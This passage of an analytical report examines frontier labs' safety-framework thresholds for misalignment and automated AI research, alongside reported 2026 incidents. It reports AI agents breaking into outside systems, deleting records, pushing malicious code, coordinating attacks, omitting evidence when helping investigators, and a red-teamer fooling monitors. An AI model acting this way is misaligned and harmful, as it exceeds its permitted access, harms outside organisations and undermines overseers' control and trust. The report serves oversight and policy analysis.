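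Google's approval rule is looser. Google can accept the risk because its safeguards are good enough, or because it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that serious harm would require. It leaves propensity out of the threshold because propensity is hard to measure, yet it can use a judgement about propensity to accept the risk from a model that has reached the threshold. It also lets development continue without approval, and it doesn't recommend a specific level of security for the model's weights, although it does for its higher thresholds.

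*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. The reviewer thinks this is arguably the most important of Google's lower thresholds to get right.

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how a company uses a model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for acting autonomously and deceptively. A company could therefore cross it without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access. This seems right, since a model that writes most of a company's safety code can do more damage than the same model answering cooking questions.

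Anthropic recommends that any developer past this point make a safety argument, which can at first rest on what its models cannot do. Later the argument will probably need internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the models tend to behave. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

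xAI's line is the only one of the four with a number. MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own apparent beliefs when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. A number lets outsiders check whether a company has kept to its limit, which is a real advantage over Google's wording. But this limit is extremely lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of the cases and pass. It is hard to think of a theory of harm on which 49% is acceptable and 51% is not. The benchmark also covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and the most serious incidents of 2026 were of a different kind.

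### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during the incident, and that about 700 took part in the attack. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own inquiry found the models had coordinated as a "collective".

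The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trouble establishing what happened. The AI models that helped them read the transcripts repeatedly left out evidence and expressed too much confidence. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

Anthropic then disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. It later found a fourth, from January.

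| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into third parties' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
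| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |

All four happened during cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational mistakes. TechSpot quoted it as describing a "failure of operational security" and conceding that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September, after a fuller investigation, Anthropic put more of the blame on the models, finding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when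 the evidence was unambiguous.

But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what it had done. This makes the incidents less alarming than a deliberate escape, although Opus 4.7 still deleted a company's records.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code.

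### Which propensity would the threshold limit?

These figures show why a threshold for propensity would be hard to write. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If that were the model's true rate of misbehaviour, a company that ran 1,000 tests would have had about a 4% chance of seeing it even once. In AISI's test, the rate was 21%. When Anthropic recreated the situation that led to the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

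The figures are not strictly comparable, because the largest sample included several models and many kinds of test. Still, Mythos 5 could probably have met a limit of one harmful action per 1,000 runs on a broad set of tests and failed it badly on a narrow one. A company that set such a limit would have to specify which situations count, and it could leave out the most important ones. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

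Better scores are hard to interpret too. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of the recreated runs. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the models took those actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. If they recognised the test, their scores could improve without any reduction in the danger, and a threshold based on those scores would reward test recognition instead of safety.

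The incidents also reverse the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 behaved badly while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. If a model treats "this is only a test" as permission, it is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real situation for a test.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's August Risk Report is the most detailed attempt so far to assess misalignment without a numerical threshold. It covers events up to 15 July and raises its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that none of the increased risk ratings went above "low".

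Anthropic divides the main risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, it breaks the expected harm down as follows:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For example, suppose a kind of misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and would kill 100,000 people without safeguards, but safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.1, or 100 deaths.

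Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, widespread misalignment is very unlikely. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Most of this argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence that Anthropic would notice.

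If that claim is wrong, several of the estimates are wrong too. In the example above, if the model could hide its conduct, good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of alignment, so the chance of misalignment might be 5%. The safeguards might also stop only half of the harm. Expected deaths would then rise to 2,500, 25 times the original figure. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of its other claims depend on the first.

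Taken at face value, Anthropic's claims imply that the risk from these three kinds is very low. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic chose "low" instead because it had become less certain of the argument. This seems like a sensible way to use a published rating, since a threshold based on test scores would have had no obvious way to reflect the company's reduced trust in its tests.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating and thinks Anthropic is probably right that its models lack strong covert capabilities for now. But he is unconvinced by its argument about safeguards against widespread misalignment, since a company that had failed to detect such misalignment would be unlikely to have dealt with it. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice its own three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

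Mowshowitz's best objection concerns the scope of the assessment, in which Anthropic looked mainly for deliberate sabotage. He thinks most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, including some to its training process. An agent that corrupts safety research while recklessly pursuing a high score could do as much harm as one that intends to corrupt it.

On 20 October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether Anthropic's argument follows from its evidence, but not whether the evidence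 is complete.

In an earlier review in March, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. An early version of the model had broken into other organisations' systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so neither Anthropic nor METR could take it into account. The rating may still have been correct, because it concerned catastrophes, not ordinary break-ins.

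### Did the incidents cross a line?

None of these incidents crossed a binding threshold for misalignment, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had one. OpenAI's closest rule requires safeguards against misalignment when a model rated High for cyberattack goes into large-scale internal deployment. It is debatable whether a test counts as deployment, even with 1,200 agents. The framework requires safeguards throughout development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating.

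Anthropic was already using its threshold, since its August report assessed Mythos 5 under it. The incidents were not the kind of sabotage the threshold describes, and they did not change what Anthropic's policy required.

Google's threshold might have worked better if it had applied to these models. After hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on another company, OpenAI would have struggled to rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Mythos 5 is a harder case because it reached the internet through somebody else's mistake and did not try to hide what it was doing. A limit on dishonesty like xAI's would probably not have covered recklessness, the main problem in all the Anthropic incidents.

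Both companies nevertheless responded strongly. OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents of similar severity. It also notified the affected organisations and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

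Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described further changes at the end of August. The company made its monitoring more thorough, secured its training and testing environments, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also added tests for the behaviour in the incidents.

These responses went well beyond what either company's framework required for misalignment. This is good evidence that companies sometimes act without a threshold, as Mowshowitz predicted. But these companies acted after their models had harmed outsiders, and under considerable public pressure. By the end of September, METR's president had testified about the incidents to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A company would face less pressure to respond to an incident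 that stayed internal.

### Would a threshold have changed the outcome?

A threshold for propensity almost certainly would not have prevented the Anthropic incidents. Anthropic's audits missed the problem, so Mythos 5 would have passed.

A threshold for ability could have helped, but only if reaching it led to containment. Suppose Anthropic had adopted Google's rule and found that Mythos 5 was stealthy enough to reach the threshold. The rule would have called for a risk assessment based largely on the same audits. Anthropic could then have concluded that the model was very unlikely to have dangerous propensities and gone ahead.

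Containment doesn't depend on that judgement. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour in tests. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

Enforcing a cyberattack threshold requires testing how well a model can hack, and companies usually switch off the model's cyber safeguards for these tests. All of the Anthropic incidents and the AISI case occurred during such tests. The testing therefore increased the danger from misalignment and deception, which had no threshold.

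A rule could address this directly. Once a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability, the company would test it without safeguards only in an environment that someone has checked for isolation, with live monitoring in case the check was wrong. The rule would depend on hacking ability, which is relatively easy to measure, so the company would not need to know what the model intends. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement for models at least as capable as Sol works on a similar principle.

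Such a rule would have weaknesses. Anthropic already meant to isolate its tests, and a written commitment does not prevent a configuration mistake. Monitors can fail too: some of Anthropic's newer ones, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. But if a company used both isolation and live monitoring, both would have to fail before anyone outside was harmed.

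### The case for continuous assessment

Some researchers think a single threshold is the wrong way to manage this risk. METR (2026) argued in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than checks on one model at release. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and how much harm it does depends on factors outside the model, such as what it can access and who is monitoring it.

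METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for several weeks and act as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

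That result concerns how well Anthropic's monitors work, which a test of Mythos 5 alone could not have shown, and it gives Anthropic something specific to fix. This is a strong argument for assessing companies as well as models, and for repeating the assessments often enough to keep up with changes in both. OpenAI took part in the pilot, and about four months later its models broke into Hugging Face.

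The quality of these assessments depends heavily on access. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic in October gave six METR staff members almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. These terms are much better than those METR had for its review of the August report, and they may let the assessors find incidents that Anthropic has missed.

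Giving assessors access does not determine what should happen when they find a problem. When Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", it took on no new obligation under its policy, and a move to "moderate" would not require it to stop using a model. A company could keep the flexibility of a general assessment and still attach consequences to the result. For example, Anthropic could promise that if the rating rose again, it would give its models no further access to sensitive systems until METR's embedded staff agreed that the monitoring was adequate. Unlike a limit on dishonesty or stealth, that promise would not require anyone to reduce a model's propensities to a single score.

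## How high are the thresholds for automated AI research, and have they been reached?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all set thresholds for automated AI research. It is easier to tie to a threshold than misalignment because a company can check whether its own research is getting faster, but can't measure a model's intentions. Anthropic gives the main reason for setting a threshold, which is that every other danger in its policy could develop very quickly if AI sped up AI research enough.

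Some of these thresholds sound extreme, such as the ability to replace a company's entire research staff. Others were much easier to reach, and in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had reached one.

### What each company counts as automated research

OpenAI calls this domain AI self-improvement. It rates a model High if the model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates a model Critical if the model can improve AI without human help. As evidence of this, OpenAI accepts either an agent that is better than human research scientists or a jump in ability as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks instead of 20), at a pace that lasts for several months.

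Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has substantially sped up progress compared with the past, though Google gives no figure for "substantially". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

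Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has become twice as fast, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The threshold also covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it finds easier to assess.

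Models can meet Anthropic's replacement test even if they cost more than the staff they replace. If Anthropic's research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would meet it, whereas Google's automation level would apply only once the models cost about $1 billion. But both companies require models to replace the people who choose what to research, and making those choices may be the hardest part of the job to automate.

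### What it takes to double progress

Doubling the rate of progress more than doubles a year's growth, because growth compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of AI grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, one year brings two years' growth, which is 81-fold (9 × 9).

Computing power depends on chips and money, so automating research does little to increase it. If computing power still grows only threefold, the remaining 27-fold gain must come from better algorithms, which is equivalent to three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

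Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to speed up algorithmic progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their output doesn't double the number of discoveries. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour.

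Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start of an acceleration. It rises to perhaps ten times after several months, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra calls this very uncertain.

The same model allows a rough comparison of the thresholds. An assistant for every researcher would at most double the labour, which would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. Algorithms supply half of the growth in Anthropic's example, so overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast.

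| Threshold | Overall speed of progress | Research labour it would take |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | About 1.2 times (implied) | 2 times |
| Google's acceleration level | "Substantially" faster | No figure |
| Anthropic's doubling test | 2 times | 9 times |
| OpenAI's Critical, by speed | 5 times, for several months | 81 times |
| Anthropic's replacement test and Google's automation level | No figure | AI does all of it |

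The labour figures depend on the model, so the 81 is only a rough estimate. The companies also use different baselines, since OpenAI compares progress with 2024 and Anthropic with the time before AI contributed much to research. But the gaps are so large that the order is probably right. OpenAI's High threshold is modest, and its Critical threshold is far more demanding than Anthropic's doubling.

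### How the thresholds changed

METR's "time horizon" gives a rough idea of what models could do when the companies wrote these definitions. It is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time.

| Date | Change | Time horizon of leading public models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI creates a "model autonomy" category | About 4 minutes |
| May 2024 | Google sets a level at algorithmic progress three times as fast | Under 10 minutes |
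| October 2024 | Anthropic sets a threshold at replacing an entry-level researcher | Under half an hour |
| February 2025 | Google drops its figure | Under an hour |
| April 2025 | OpenAI gives AI self-improvement its own category | One to two hours |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the entry-level researcher | About 12 hours |

OpenAI's first category combined self-improvement with autonomous replication. Its Critical level covered a model that could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. If efficiency triples in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, that discovery would be worth about eight months of progress. OpenAI's 2025 version sets a much higher threshold, a fivefold speed-up.

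OpenAI separated replication from self-improvement because it considered the threat models for replication immature, but thought runaway self-improvement might be impossible to reverse. When it made the change, no OpenAI model had been rated above Medium for autonomy, so the higher Critical level didn't exempt any existing model from a threshold.

Google's original figure was more useful than the wording that replaced it. That figure, algorithmic progress at three times the normal speed, is exactly what Anthropic's doubling requires in its own example, where the growth of computing power doesn't change. If Google had kept the number, outsiders could have held both companies to nearly the same standard.

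Anthropic's 2024 policy included an early form of the doubling test alongside the entry-level researcher test. It compared progress with the 2018 to 2024 average, which Anthropic put at about 35-fold a year. Doubling the pace squares the yearly figure, so the test required roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. Anthropic's current example starts from 9-fold a year, which doubles to 81-fold. The 9 is only an illustration, but the difference shows how much the test depends on its baseline.

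### The end of the entry-level threshold

Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold shortly after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on the company's automated tests that the tests could no longer show it was below the threshold. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar problem with METR's tasks, where the estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours.

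Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also pointed to its own earlier research showing that people answer such questions unreliably. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked that AI might speed up research a lot before it could replace anyone. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

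This change best fits the charge that companies raise thresholds as their models approach them. When Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model could replace one junior researcher, it adopted a threshold of replacing all of them. But it had little to gain, because crossing the old threshold would have required a level of security it already had and a written argument about misalignment that it was already producing.

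The main loss from dropping the entry-level researcher threshold was an early warning. Anthropic seems to recognise this, because it writes in its current policy that it "may be sensible to add" earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, and the entry-level threshold would have been one of these.

Anthropic also made the doubling test harder to meet. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, required progress to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest rate Anthropic had observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend also had to seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

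If the fastest such period was 1.25 times as fast as the expected rate, the threshold would rise from 2 to 2.5 times the expected rate, or from 81-fold to 243-fold growth in a year.

The stricter comparison makes sense because an ordinary recovery looks like acceleration when a company measures itself against a slow period. But the timing was poor, because the July version took effect one week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic pointed out the change in its August Risk Report, and Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. Anthropic declared the stricter threshold met four months later, so the change did not keep it below the threshold for long, if at all.

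### Less than two, or roughly two?

Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in the August report, but with noticeably less confidence, according to ai.rud.is. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, slightly below the older Mythos Preview's 54.8%.

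The published report described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. METR read an unpublished version that stated this with less certainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

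METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR therefore found it plausible that the models of 15 July, the last day the report covered, had crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

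### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a much larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

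Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to between 17-fold and 729-fold growth in a year.

The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from a design by the research group Epoch AI, combining many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

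When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

The estimates rose as evidence came in. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and later one of about 1.7 times. The figure reached 1.9 only after METR added recent internal models. People who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was one big jump and that the trend had not changed lastingly.

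### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Faster progress counts under the doubling test only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

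That easily satisfies the condition about automation but makes the comparison with normal progress harder to meet. Suppose the rate of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2, so doubling it would require a rate of 2.4. On this strict reading, METR's central estimates put Anthropic at about 1.7 times the rate it would have reached without AI, below the threshold.

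Cotra read the same study and policy and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The uncertainty is wide enough that either answer could be right.

Cotra also points out that the ten-fold increase in labour implied by the simple model is close to the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions. The two numbers may agree by chance, especially since METR had already found that people judge such speed-ups badly.

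One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. That would speed up research considerably, but researchers may still have to wait for computing power to run the experiments, and then have to decide what to try next.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on public models two weeks later, including results on tasks that depend more on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI can therefore make researchers much faster while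 remaining far from replacing them, so a company could meet the doubling test long before the replacement test.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because of the redactions described earlier. Anthropic told METR that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. This is a fair reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would spread the danger that the threshold is meant to address. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, and METR itself pointed out that they leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement.

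### Anthropic's determination

Anthropic announced its conclusion in the documents for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold.

The policy's doubling test covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, so Anthropic can rely on expectations of future models, as it did here. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold. It called that judgement "uncertain", but wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

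The two documents are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the whole company. Using a forecast also makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research that caused the doubling is months old and the models that did that research are already helping to build their successors.

Nobody outside Anthropic can test the forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it removed its forecasts, along with other material, from METR's study. The secrecy matters less than usual here, because Anthropic used the forecast to declare a threshold met, and a company trying to avoid its own rules would have waited for more data.

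But a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose bad news early. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have published the determination in November if it weren't filing a prospectus.

### Why Google reports no speed-up

Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not accelerated significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

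The amount of code AI writes doesn't explain the difference between the two companies. In June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*, and AI wrote most of Google's production code too. A company can automate most of its programming without speeding up its progress if something else was holding it back. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. This measure is broader but still doesn't show how fast the research is going.

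Google may be using AI less effectively than Anthropic, or Anthropic may be overestimating its own acceleration. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That could still fit with a steady rate of progress if new ideas have become harder to find and AI is making up for the difficulty. Such help would not count toward Google's threshold, which measures the change in speed and not how much the company depends on AI.

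OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and has not rated any model higher. On the simple model above, High corresponds to a much smaller speed-up than the one Anthropic expects, so the two announcements do not mean that the companies are at the same point.

### What followed, and what is left

For OpenAI, a High rating in self-improvement calls for strong security against theft of the model. Only Critical would require a halt.

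Anthropic's determination has had few visible consequences. By 2 December, the company had not replaced the July version of its policy, though it had promised further reports. The plans attached to the threshold, such as logging critical development work, are worth carrying out, but none of them would slow the research.

Anthropic's commitment to delay development when it has a clear lead is unlikely to apply, because OpenAI's rating of Astra makes such a lead hard to prove. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced at the end of November may not help either, because the acceleration comes from models that its own researchers can keep using.

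Amodei's outline for legislation addresses the problem more directly. It includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without needing people. Anthropic could have attached such a limit to its own threshold, though it would have faced the usual objection that its competitors would carry on.

The thresholds the companies have met can no longer fairly be called extreme. OpenAI's High threshold was always modest. Anthropic's doubling threshold did look extreme in October 2024, when leading models could handle only tasks of less than half an hour. It came within reach sooner than even specialists expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

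OpenAI's Critical threshold, Google's automation level and Anthropic's replacement test still seem out of reach, since all three would require models with much better judgement than METR found in November. That may change soon, because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

OpenAI would have to halt at its remaining threshold. Anthropic has no higher threshold for automated research, because the replacement test and the doubling test trigger the same response. Anthropic's policy would require nothing new if the company's progress went from twice the normal rate to four times, or if its models became able to replace its whole research staff.

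## Which thresholds have current models crossed, and what happened next?

Developers began treating models as having crossed thresholds within weeks of OpenAI's April 2025 framework revision. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help people with a basic technical background make a weapon such as a pathogen. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about one of its products in July, and the companies have declared several more crossings since.

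| Date | Model | Threshold | Consequence promised | Consequence carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's alert threshold for cyberattack | A response plan | Google sped up its work on safeguards |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards and security | In place at release |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High for biological and chemical weapons | Misuse safeguards before release, and stronger security | Safeguards active at release |
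| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High for cyberattack | The same, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Misuse safeguards at release, but gaps in internal monitoring |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical for cyberattack | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security good enough for Critical | A partial pause and new controls, then release with limited cyber access |
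| November 2026 | Future models that Anthropic expects | Anthropic's doubling test for automated research | Logging, security and alignment projects, and in some cases outside review | Little visible change by early December |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's High for self-improvement | Stronger security | OpenAI says it strengthened security and monitoring |

Some of the crossings in the table are less definite than they look. In biology, both companies acted because they could not show that their models were harmless. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company decided to "treat" the product as High. When OpenAI did the same for GPT-5, it added that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google's entry is weaker still because its model reached only the alert threshold, not the CCL. Google reported the same result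 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

High has since become a normal rating for OpenAI's models. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for both biology and cyberattack, and in September 2026 it gave the same two ratings to GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest new model. The threshold still requires OpenAI to put safeguards on each of these models, but a High rating no longer shows which of them is unusually dangerous.

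OpenAI kept its promise about internal use less fully than its promise about misuse. In August 2026, six months after releasing its first model classified as High for cyberattack capability, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had missed some of the training runs and other internal work in which models used tools.

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at a level where the company had promised to halt development, so it is the best test of whether these commitments constrain developers.

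### Astra from warning to release

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though every new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

Astra went from first warning to release in 27 days:

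- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules.
- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training, said that its largest planned run was still on hold, and announced that it would rewrite its framework.
- 28 August: It restarted the large run.
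- 1 September: It designated Astra Critical and said in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release.
- 3 September: It released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

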